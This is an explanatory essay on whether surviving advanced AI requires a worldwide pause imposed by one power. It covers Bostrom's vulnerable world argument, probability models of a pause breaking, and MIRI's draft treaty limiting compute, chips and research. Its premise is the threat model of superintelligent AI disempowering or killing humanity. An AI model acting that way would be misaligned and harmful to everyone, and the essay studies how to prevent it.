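# Does surviving advanced AI depend on a global pause enforced by a single power?

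## What the claim says

A global AI pause would halt worldwide development of AI systems more capable than existing ones until the world meets conditions set in advance. Its advocates mostly fear superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think it could kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's ability to shape its own future. The risk of either outcome is called existential risk.

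Support for some kind of stop has grown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for superintelligence to be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. By July 2026, researchers at OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, said that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

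Some people who share the fear also think a pause will hold only if one authority can impose it on every state. They reason that countries compete, that no police force has power over them, and that a country that kept building while the others stopped might gain enormous wealth and military power. The full claim is that whether humanity survives advanced AI depends mainly on a global pause enforced by a single power.

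That sentence contains four claims, and they come apart:

1. Without intervention, advanced AI is likely enough to end or disempower humanity that the world should take drastic measures.
2. Only a worldwide pause lowers that risk enough.
3. Only a single enforcer, meaning one authority able to impose a pause on every state, can make the pause hold.
4. Such an enforcer can arise in time, and would be less dangerous than the AI it stops.

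The whole claim requires all four steps to be true. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 24% chance.

### What a pause would have to stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, together with the research and training that produce their successors. Engineers create such a system through automated training rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, until the system performs well. This takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in large data centres that draw a lot of electricity, as well as good algorithms and people able to improve them. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a halt, estimate that there are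 thousands or tens of thousands of such people worldwide.

Chips are the easiest of these to control. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here only for himself, points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the most advanced chips depend on a handful of firms, such as ASML and TSMC. He treats this as a main source of leverage. Chatham House, a British policy institute, finds that most frontier research, investment and computing power are also concentrated in the United States and China, though it expects more countries to become competitive if current trends continue.

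The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that already existed when the draft was written and took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more computing power outside monitored facilities than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025. Existing systems could stay in use. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, predicts that most people would notice only that ChatGPT changed less often.

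A limit on compute would become less effective over time, however, because better algorithms lower the compute needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, ever smaller clusters of chips would become dangerous, and eventually perhaps consumer computers. They therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well, though they say restricting research is normally a bad idea. Such research is also harder to police than compute, since a few people working in secret are much less visible than a data centre.

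Parties to a pause would need verification, a way to check that the others are complying. They would also care about breakout time, how long a party that abandoned the pause would need to build the forbidden AI. The MIRI draft leaves existing chips in place under monitoring, which it acknowledges could make breakout quick. Scrapping the chips and their supply chain might extend breakout time to a decade or more, but it would also end AI uses that almost nobody objects to.

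### Pause, slowdown and permanent ban

People use "pause" loosely, which causes some of the disagreements about it. A slowdown lets frontier development continue at a lower speed. The forecaster Daniel Eth, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and "pacing" to not bolting a rocket engine onto the car. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a national stop as the first of several options, in which the US government would order its own companies to stop improving frontier models for a time. That would bind only one country, whereas the four steps concern every country.

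The difference matters for step 3. As the essay *Deconfusing Pauses: Long Term Moratorium vs Slowing AI* explains, slowing can work piecemeal. Safety rules, liability and cost each add some delay, and a leading state can start without an agreement. A lasting moratorium has to cover everyone and deal with ways of building AI that nobody has invented yet, and it may need to be backed by the threat of force. The argument for a single enforcer therefore gets stronger the longer the stop is meant to last, and is weak if the goal is only to slow down.

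A permanent ban has no conditions for lifting it. One commenter on the same essay would welcome a moratorium of years or decades but thinks a permanent one would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would require either an end to scientific progress in general or constant surveillance of everybody. Another thinks that narrower restrictions might be enough, and that stopping for much longer than decades could be very desirable. A September 2026 listing on the EA Forum's *AI moratorium* page describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combines a ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI.

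A pause is temporary in practice only if the conditions for lifting it can be met; otherwise it amounts to a permanent ban. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting theirs when alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) has succeeded consistently for years, experts agree that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse exist. They expect this could take decades. Carlsmith warns against demanding anything like a formal proof of safety, because other dangers accumulate during the wait. Rather than one long pause, he prefers a standard for each new level of capability that developers must meet before proceeding.

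### Who could enforce it

The single power could be a world government, a hegemon, or a coalition that acts as one. A world government would hold a monopoly on force over the whole planet, as a state does within its borders. A hegemon is a state strong enough to set rules for all the others without formally governing them. It could forbid frontier AI abroad by controlling chips or threatening attack.

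The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a wider term, singleton, for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) counts world government as one type among many. A superintelligent machine could also be a singleton, as could a universal, self-enforcing moral code. A singleton has more power than a pause requires. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control such things as taxation and the allocation of territory, whereas an authority able to stop AI training everywhere might have no say over taxes. Matolcsi (2026), in *Pause at Least After Unipolarity*, describes an arrangement between these two, a worldwide monopoly on violence that leaves countries sovereign except over military matters and the building of more powerful AI, and says he "wouldn't quite call it world government".

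The definition of a single power is hard to apply to coalitions. The MIRI agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues has an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Together they could put heavy pressure on almost any other country, starting with sanctions and, if necessary, going as far as disrupting a forbidden project. To a small state this would look very much like a single enforcer. But if either the United States or China changed its mind, only the other could make it comply, by threats. A coalition counts as a single power only if it can enforce the pause against its own strongest members. The MIRI proposal doesn't meet that test, so it is an agreement between great powers. Its supporters therefore disagree less than it seems with those who insist on a single enforcer. Both groups think someone must be able to coerce the holdouts, but they disagree about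 whether any authority must stand above the two largest powers.

Any enforcer would also work largely through existing states. Some of them lack the state capacity for this, meaning the ability to carry out their decisions across their territory. States also differ in political culture, the shared habits and beliefs about what government may forbid, whose expertise counts and how much risk is acceptable. A government that is willing and able to stop AI research would need very little forcing.

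### Where people leave the argument

Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, rejects step 1. He regards AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous as physics and biology are, though perhaps more so. On this view, the case for a prolonged ban fails, and AI needs only the sort of risk management that other sciences already have. Estimates of the risk differ enormously, and so do views on how much risk would justify a halt. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction is more than enough.

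Someone who accepts step 1 may still think that other measures lower the risk enough. The most obvious is technical safety research, especially if AI systems can do much of it themselves. Another is for one cautious developer or country to get far enough ahead that it can slow down on its own and spend the time on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". But a lead may give it very little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the United States could stop for around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would likely catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are rough, but they are the main reason step 2 includes the word "worldwide".

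The next group to reject the claim, and the largest, wants a worldwide pause but thinks that states can keep one without a higher authority over them. MIRI's researchers hold this view. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also takes it, relying on an alliance of major powers whose leaders believe that their own survival is at stake. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that a credible slowdown would need several frontier companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. That arrangement also puts no sovereign above them. Mutual deterrence is a less friendly version, in which each power holds back because its rivals would sabotage any project that got too far. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that ordinary regulation could be enough, as it was when American nuclear power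 stalled for decades and no police state appeared.

Steps 1 to 3 describe a predicament, and they could all be true even if no acceptable enforcer is available. Step 4 turns them into advice, which can fail because there is too little time to follow it. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments may be losing their ability to restrain AI at all, and a world government would presumably take longer to build than a treaty. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a quicker route to a single power, in which the first project to build human-level AI might go on to develop superintelligence and become a de facto world government. But by then the superintelligence that the pause was meant to prevent would already exist.

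A person can also reject step 4 because the enforcing power would itself be dangerous. Carlsmith doubts that a world government would be desirable even if it significantly lowered the risk from AI, because of the other risks of so much central power. The worst of these is lock-in, a political order practically impossible to change. Someone who accepts the first three steps but rejects the fourth has two options, both uncomfortable given what they already believe. They can settle for a weaker pause and hope it works, or put everything into safety research.

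*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a paper by MIRI researchers, compares the main rival positions by rating four scenarios on how much of each danger they carry. "Loss of control" here means AI disempowering humanity.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt (a pause by international coordination) | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
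| Threat of Sabotage (mutual deterrence) | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| US National Project (one country's lead) | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch (no global pause) | High | High | Mid | Mid |

The ratings are judgements by people who say they prefer the scenario in the first row. None of the four scenarios in the table is a pause imposed by a single power. The US National Project comes closest in concentrating power, since it aims for unilateral American control of AI worldwide, but the United States gains that control by racing to build the dangerous systems first.

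### What "mainly" adds

A pause is useful if it lowers the risk. The claim that survival depends *mainly* on a pause is much stronger. It means that the risk is high without a pause and low with one, and that nothing else would achieve most of that reduction.

Two hypothetical cases show the difference between needing a pause and benefiting from one. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 90% without a pause and 20% with one, and no other measure gets it below 80%. Survival then depends on the pause. Now suppose the chance is 20% without a pause and 12% with one, and better safety research alone would lower it to 13%. The pause still removes eight percentage points of risk, an enormous benefit when everyone's life is at stake. But humanity would probably have survived without it, and research would have reduced the risk by nearly as much.

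Carlsmith holds a more moderate view of this kind. He wants governments to prepare to restrain AI and thinks that even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference, but he disagrees with those who would abandon safety research and campaign almost exclusively for restraint. Barnett and Scher, who strongly advocate a halt, also acknowledge that their favoured scenario is not a complete strategy, because someone must still use the time to learn how to build the technology safely.

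The word "mainly" also affects the claim about a single enforcer. Suppose an agreement between the great powers would hold for three years and then collapse. Whether that refutes or confirms step 3 depends on how much three years would reduce the risk. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a pause would be the most valuable for alignment research, in which case a treaty that eventually fails could still deliver most of the benefit. Scher and colleagues allow that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they worry that it would not be enough and want the option of stopping for decades. A single enforcer would have to be justified by what it adds in those later decades.

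## The case that only a single power can stop AI

When many independent parties can each do something dangerous and nobody can overrule them, one of them probably will eventually. The case for a single enforcer applies this reasoning to governments. Bostrom thinks the concept of a singleton, a single power governing the world, is useful because every kind, from a democratic world republic to a world dictatorship, can solve coordination problems that rival powers may be unable to solve. His list of these problems starts with dangerous arms races. It also includes a wasteful race for resources in space, and the possibility that one state or elite gains a decisive technological advantage, such as superintelligence, and uses it to harm everyone else.

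Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, since human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers through city-states to nation states and international institutions. That could take centuries, so the prediction is of little use to anyone who wants a pause soon. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) argues that humanity might need something like a single power sooner.

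### Technologies a divided world might not survive

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

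Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom imagines a world where a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. Szilard couldn't have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. The government might have closed every physics department, but some of the banned physicists would have worked out why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. After bombs had destroyed a few cities, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, using constant surveillance and executions on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario and describes the pessimistic one as a complete collapse of law and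 order.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. *Limited preventive policing.* States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
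2. *Limited global governance.* The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where states think their vital security is at stake.
3. *Diverse motives.* Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He thinks even this, though far short of extinction, could be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

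Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability that can make a technology a black ball. A world authority would help with some of them more than others.

| Type | Who does the damage, and why | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few people with unusual motives, because mass destruction has become easy | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a bomb from common materials |
| 2a | A few powerful actors, because they have strong incentives to do it | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first in a nuclear war survives |
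| 2b | A great many actors, each doing slight harm for private gain | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | Well-meaning actors who would have gone ahead even if perfectly coordinated | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter |

Type 2a matters most for AI. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a fairly secure ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because missile submarines were so hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, the side that struck first would have destroyed the other and escaped mostly unharmed. Each government would then have had a reason to attack simply because the other had one, even if neither wanted a war.

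### Which type AI would be

Bostrom classifies a race to build superintelligence as type 2a. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

Bostrom describes a similar dilemma in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of its physicists, worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations correctly indicated that it wouldn't. But nuclear scientists could also be badly wrong. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Bostrom imagines that the earlier calculation had shown a 1% chance of ending life on Earth, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The project's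 leaders would presumably have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler wouldn't, so they might have gone ahead.

Supporters of a pause say something very similar is happening now. A government or company can believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and still keep building it, because it expects a less careful rival to build it if it stops. Explaining the danger to everyone doesn't solve this, since the leaders in Bostrom's example already understood it.

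AI could also move from one type to another. Only a few companies and states can train a frontier system today. If algorithmic progress brought dangerous AI within reach of small groups, it would become a type 1 problem, and someone would have to watch individuals as well as governments. It would be a type 0 problem if every government carefully examined a new system and wrongly agreed that it was safe. Rivalry would play no part in the resulting disaster, and a world government that made the same mistake would also have gone ahead.

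### Why Bostrom arrives at global governance

There are four ways in principle to protect a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, strengthen preventive policing, or establish effective global governance.

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself count as an existential catastrophe. But he would discourage particular dangerous lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs. An AI pause is a restriction of this narrower kind, so his argument doesn't rule it out. However, he doubts that one actor's caution achieves much when its competitors carry on, so a restriction still needs someone to enforce it.

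Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from easy nukes. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because the number of such people needed for a new weapon to do its damage could be anywhere from one to hundreds. Motives matter much more when only a few states are dangerous. Safe first strike would be far less alarming, he says, if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Opponents of a single enforcer could therefore argue that if only the United States and China could build superintelligence in the next few years, changing the minds of two governments might be enough, and that although this would be hard, so would creating a world government.

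Preventive policing can stop individuals, but a state with perfect control of its own territory can still race against its neighbours. Strong control at home may even make conflict between states worse, since the bloodiest interstate wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

The remaining option is global governance. Bostrom thinks an authority that can overrule states would make the problem of safe first strike trivial to solve. It would order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary, perhaps keeping its own arsenal in case someone tries to rebuild. Surveillance and global governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, so science could continue even in a vulnerable world.

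His evidence that states can't manage without such an authority comes mainly from the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger. Getting rid of most of their weapons would have reduced that danger substantially and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

One reply is that nuclear weapons weren't dangerous enough to make governments cooperate, but that something worse would be. Bostrom thinks this is a shaky basis for the survival of civilisation, because a worse technology may also give states stronger reasons to cheat. AI seems to fit his worry, since breaking a pause could be very profitable, whereas a nuclear arsenal costs money to maintain.

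The Cold War is ambiguous evidence, though. The superpowers failed to disarm, but they avoided destroying each other without any authority above them. Bostrom reports that scholars disagree about how lucky this was. One estimate put the chance of avoiding nuclear war below 50%, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the risk was always very low. If Waltz and Mueller are right, the same history could be a sign that rival states manage extreme dangers fairly well. Bostrom also grants that states successfully dealt with ozone layer damage through a treaty, the Montreal Protocol.

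His point about timing is harder to answer. Governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and build the institutions. Holdouts can delay this for decades, and by the time one agrees, another may have changed its mind. A dominant power could impose a solution faster, but only if that power already existed when the danger became clear. So supporters of a single enforcer have to create it early, while many governments still see no need for one.

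The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable as technology advances and warns against relying too heavily on governance. His doubt weakens the general case for a world authority, but it has less force against someone who has separate reasons to think superintelligence in particular would be deadly.

### From Bostrom's argument to the full claim

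Bostrom doesn't assert the full claim about AI. He considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, he says, that is a considerable reason for stronger policing and global governance, but it must be weighed against others, such as the danger of tyranny. He doesn't say which considerations are stronger overall.

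He also does not insist on a world state, since powerful multilateral institutions could provide the governance he has in mind. A single superpower could "theoretically" provide it too, if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Either could leave most of politics alone, because it would need power only over the few problems where a failure to cooperate would devastate civilisation.

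This means his argument does not fully support step 3, the claim that only a single enforcer can make a pause hold. He asks what would give humanity a *general* ability to survive whatever comes out of the urn. A pause concerns one technology, which currently depends on chips from a handful of firms. For particular dangers, Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures, such as tracking equipment and monitoring laboratories, although he warns that their protection may be temporary. He also defines effective global governance by its ability to secure cooperation between states even when they have very strong incentives to cheat or stay out. A treaty that achieved this would qualify, so the definition doesn't settle whether a single enforcer is necessary.

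Outright defenders of the full claim are hard to find. A comment on *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* comes closer than most. The 2025 book under review calls for a treaty, but the commenter thinks a treaty can't do what the book asks of it. The commenter says measures that might match the threat include creating a world government and using it to ban AI, or confining everyone who knows how to build AI and hunting down those who refuse. The commenter would accept the risk of nuclear war with China to carry out such measures.

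Even this commenter doesn't endorse all four steps. They call world government almost impossible to create and don't expect either measure to succeed, so they reject step 4. The comment reads more as despair than as a proposal. Another participant replied that a few large countries could agree to destroy any data centre they couldn't monitor. This person thought that was also unlikely, but that it would take vastly less effort than creating a world government.

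### When competition makes the decisions

Bostrom's black balls destroy civilisation quickly, but another argument for central power concerns a gradual loss of control that need not involve a sudden catastrophe. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the result an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers suffered more malnutrition and disease than hunter-gatherers did, but a given area of land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, although no one had decided that humanity should.

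Something similar could happen with digital minds that are easy to copy and modify. Competition would favour the versions that did their jobs best, and over time this could change what they wanted. If such minds ran most of the economy and made most of the decisions, the world would come to reflect goals that no human had picked. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might lose conscious experience because it did not help them compete.

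Three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could forbid practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want. Strong multilateral coordination could let states hold back together. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore its competitors, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers had ships that could reach them. If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, a lower limit on the probability follows:

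P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi doesn't recommend particular numbers, but someone who put the three probabilities at 80%, 70% and 70%, for example, would have to accept at least a 39% chance of an evolutionary future, before allowing for the possibility that extinction or an AI takeover comes first. To dismiss the danger, someone would have to be very confident that at least one of the three safeguards will appear.

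World government is only one of them, and Assadi suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising, partly because a world government could become a global tyranny. Coordination sometimes works without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot each day. They watched one another and needed no outside authority. Fishers can easily see a neighbour's boat in the wrong place, but a hidden AI project could be much harder to spot, and no court can hold states to their promises.

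The argument also gives little support to a temporary pause, because competition would start again when the pause ended. Preventing an evolutionary future requires a lasting arrangement. Assadi points out that even a world government that survived for a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the future if it then split into competing states. Someone who wants 20 years for safety research needs a much less durable arrangement.

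### The weakest link

A pause is more likely to break when more independent actors are able to break it. Suppose ten governments could build the forbidden AI and each has a 2% chance per year of breaking the pause, independently of the others. (The 2% is made up, since nobody knows the real figure.) The chance that all ten comply for a year is 0.98^10, or about 82%, and the chance that they all comply for 20 years is 0.98^200, or less than 2%. The pause therefore has about a 98% chance of breaking within 20 years. If only one authority could break it, with the same 2% yearly chance, that probability would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

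This can happen even if none of the ten governments is reckless. Bostrom and his co-authors describe a "unilateralist's curse": actors who share the same goals will still judge a risky step differently, because they see different evidence and reason about it differently, and when any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic goes first. Ten governments that all dread extinction could therefore still see a pause broken by whichever one most underestimated the danger.

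The example assumes that the ten governments decide independently. Real governments react to the same events, such as a scientific breakthrough or a war. If all ten would break the pause in exactly the same circumstances, the probability of failure would fall to 33%, the same as for one government. But the overlap has to be very large to make much difference. If half of each government's 2% risk comes from events that would make all ten break the pause, the probability of failure is still about 89%. If three quarters comes from such events, it is about 73%.

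The assumption that every government is equally likely to break the pause is less important. If one government had an 11% chance each year and the other nine had 1% each, the average would still be 2%, and the chance of the pause breaking within 20 years would still be about 98%. Having fewer capable governments would reduce the risk much more. With only two, each at 2%, the chance falls to about 55%. This is roughly the situation if only the United States and China can build the dangerous systems, and the risk grows as other countries catch up.

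A bigger weakness of the original comparison is that it assumes that every attempt to break the pause succeeds. Governments can watch and stop one another, and a single enforcer would still have to catch other governments when they cheat. The table shows what happens if enforcement stops nine attempts in ten and the pause then continues.

| Who might break the pause, each trying with a 2% chance per year | Chance that it breaks within 20 years |
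|---|---|
| Ten governments, with nobody stopping them | 98% |
| Two great powers nobody can stop, and eight governments they police | 68% |
| One hegemon nobody can stop, and nine governments it polices | 53% |
| Ten governments, all effectively policed by the rest | 33% |
| One authority, with nobody else able to try | 33% |

Most of the improvement comes from stopping attempts, no matter who stops them. Ten governments that reliably police one another do as well as the lone ruler in the original example, and better than a hegemon whose subjects still try to cheat. But the strongest countries are the hardest to police. If nobody can stop the United States or China, replacing the pair with one hegemon lowers the risk from 68% to 53%. That drop is much smaller than the one from 98% to 33%, and it assumes that the hegemon can stop its former rival as reliably as it stops a small country.

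These calculations assume that the ruler has the same 2% yearly chance of breaking the pause as any other government. On these numbers, a lone ruler would still do better than ten unpoliced governments unless its own chance exceeded 18%. With only two unpoliced governments, that threshold drops to about 4%.

The ruler's figure could be lower than 2%, because the ruler has no rival to fear, and fear of rivals is the main motive in Bostrom's account of the race. But no one can punish the ruler, and it may want superintelligence for the wealth or to secure its rule. It may also misjudge the risk. Bostrom allows that much stronger surveillance powers could make leaders either more or less prone to foolish decisions.

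A single authority can also change hands. Bostrom notes that during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The 2% has to cover both the people who hold the enforcer's power at the start and everyone who might seize it over 20 years.

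## The case for a pause agreed between the great powers

The United States and China lead the world in frontier AI, so supporters of an agreed pause think those two governments could do most of what others would ask of a world government. If both concluded that superintelligence threatened their own survival, they could stop their companies, check on each other and put pressure on everyone else, and neither would have to accept a ruler. Supporters of this view accept step 2 but reject step 3. MIRI drafted such an agreement in November 2025.

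### Why both countries have to stop

Scher and colleagues estimate that China is about six months behind the United States, and that the next country is a couple of years behind those two. The argument for including both countries in a pause, and then everyone else, rests on these gaps. If the leaders paused, and a country that caught up then continued at the pace they would have kept, superintelligence would arrive later by roughly the length of the gap, in a country that had never agreed to be careful.

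Newer estimates of the American lead over China are slightly longer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses about seven months. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the lead at perhaps eight months, and its author is unsure whether it will grow or shrink. On any of these estimates, an American pause that China ignored would stop making a difference within a year.

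A lone American pause may do more than the gap suggests, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, thinks Chinese companies advance largely by building on American work, so slowing the United States would slow China too. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report from an interview with him that he now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If he is right, Washington would give up less by acting first. But Chinese companies could still do their own research once they had less to copy.

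The estimate of a couple of years for everyone else is less reliable, because a third country would need chips, and the United States and China have a lot of influence over who gets them. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says no other countries could do much with AI and treats including them in a deal as a nice gesture. Scher and colleagues think the rest of the world has to be included, by persuasion or otherwise. If the post is right, a pause needs much less coercion than MIRI has planned for.

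### How MIRI's agreement would work

The United States and China might remain the only members of the Executive Council even after other countries joined the agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the council would act by unanimous consent. A Coalition Technical Body under it would track chips, review training runs and update the technical limits. The body's director-general could change an important limit alone in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

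The first set of rules covers training. The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is well below what leading companies already use. By one estimate, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning a run in the monitored range, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, would have to hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and wait until both American and Chinese inspectors approved, so either country could block the run. The technical body could also examine the model partway through and pause the run.

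The second set of rules covers chips. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, which is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations, so a laboratory could not easily use them to break the main training ban. It could pass the lower limit for post-training in about five months, however, and governments would need intelligence work and whistleblowers to catch that.

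Governments would also have to find the chips companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. The researchers suggest combining sales records, electricity use, intelligence reports and inspections at short notice. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close.

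Limits on hardware would gradually become less effective as algorithms improved, so a third set of rules restricts research. The technical body would keep a list of restricted research, including work on training spread across many sites, more efficient AI chips, and new methods that sharply raise a general system's abilities or cut the computing it needs. It could place some of this work under review and prohibit the rest. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars could continue. MIRI's researchers point to American nuclear law, under which some information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and to a centre that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't have to build weapons.

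The last part deals with countries that refuse. Members would stop selling them AI chips and the equipment for making chips. If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could restrict its trade, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could attack the facilities, electronically or with weapons. The draft would require attackers to try other methods first (except in an emergency), limit the harm to bystanders, explain themselves publicly and stop once the forbidden work stopped. The Executive Council would review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

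Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would lose money. They don't expect governments to sign all this at once. The two countries might begin by promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then open secure lines between officials and warn each other about large training runs. Binding limits would come later.

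This gradual route is hard to reconcile with MIRI's urgency. Scher and colleagues want the pause to begin before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is much more invasive. They thought the agreement would work if countries adopted it in 2025, but warned that this could change. If governments spend years building confidence in each other first, the agreement may no longer be enough.

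### Why reluctant states would comply

An agreement between two countries doesn't oblige a third to do anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that no government would want to build superintelligence if it understood the danger. North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, but it hasn't used them, because its leaders don't want to die. Yudkowsky and Soares think people who expect a country to cheat are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of enormous wealth and power and a 5% chance that everyone dies. They concede that such leaders might go ahead, but think those odds are badly wrong.

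Many experts put the chance of extinction from advanced AI at around 10%, according to Scher and colleagues. A government that believed this might prefer that nobody build superintelligence and still build it, because it feared its rivals or badly wanted the benefits. Fear of extinction alone would keep every country to a pause only if leaders everywhere were far more pessimistic than many experts are.

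Yudkowsky and Soares's second answer for leaders who aren't convinced is deterrence. If the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all made it clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, even a leader who thought they were mistaken probably wouldn't want to test them. If one did, the coalition might have to use force. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

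That strike hit a country without nuclear weapons. Attacking a data centre in North Korea or Pakistan would be much more dangerous for a coalition. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a milder form of pressure in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under the treaty, only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. A country that stayed out would lose access to much of the AI still open to members, which is probably a better reason for most governments to join than the threat of bombing.

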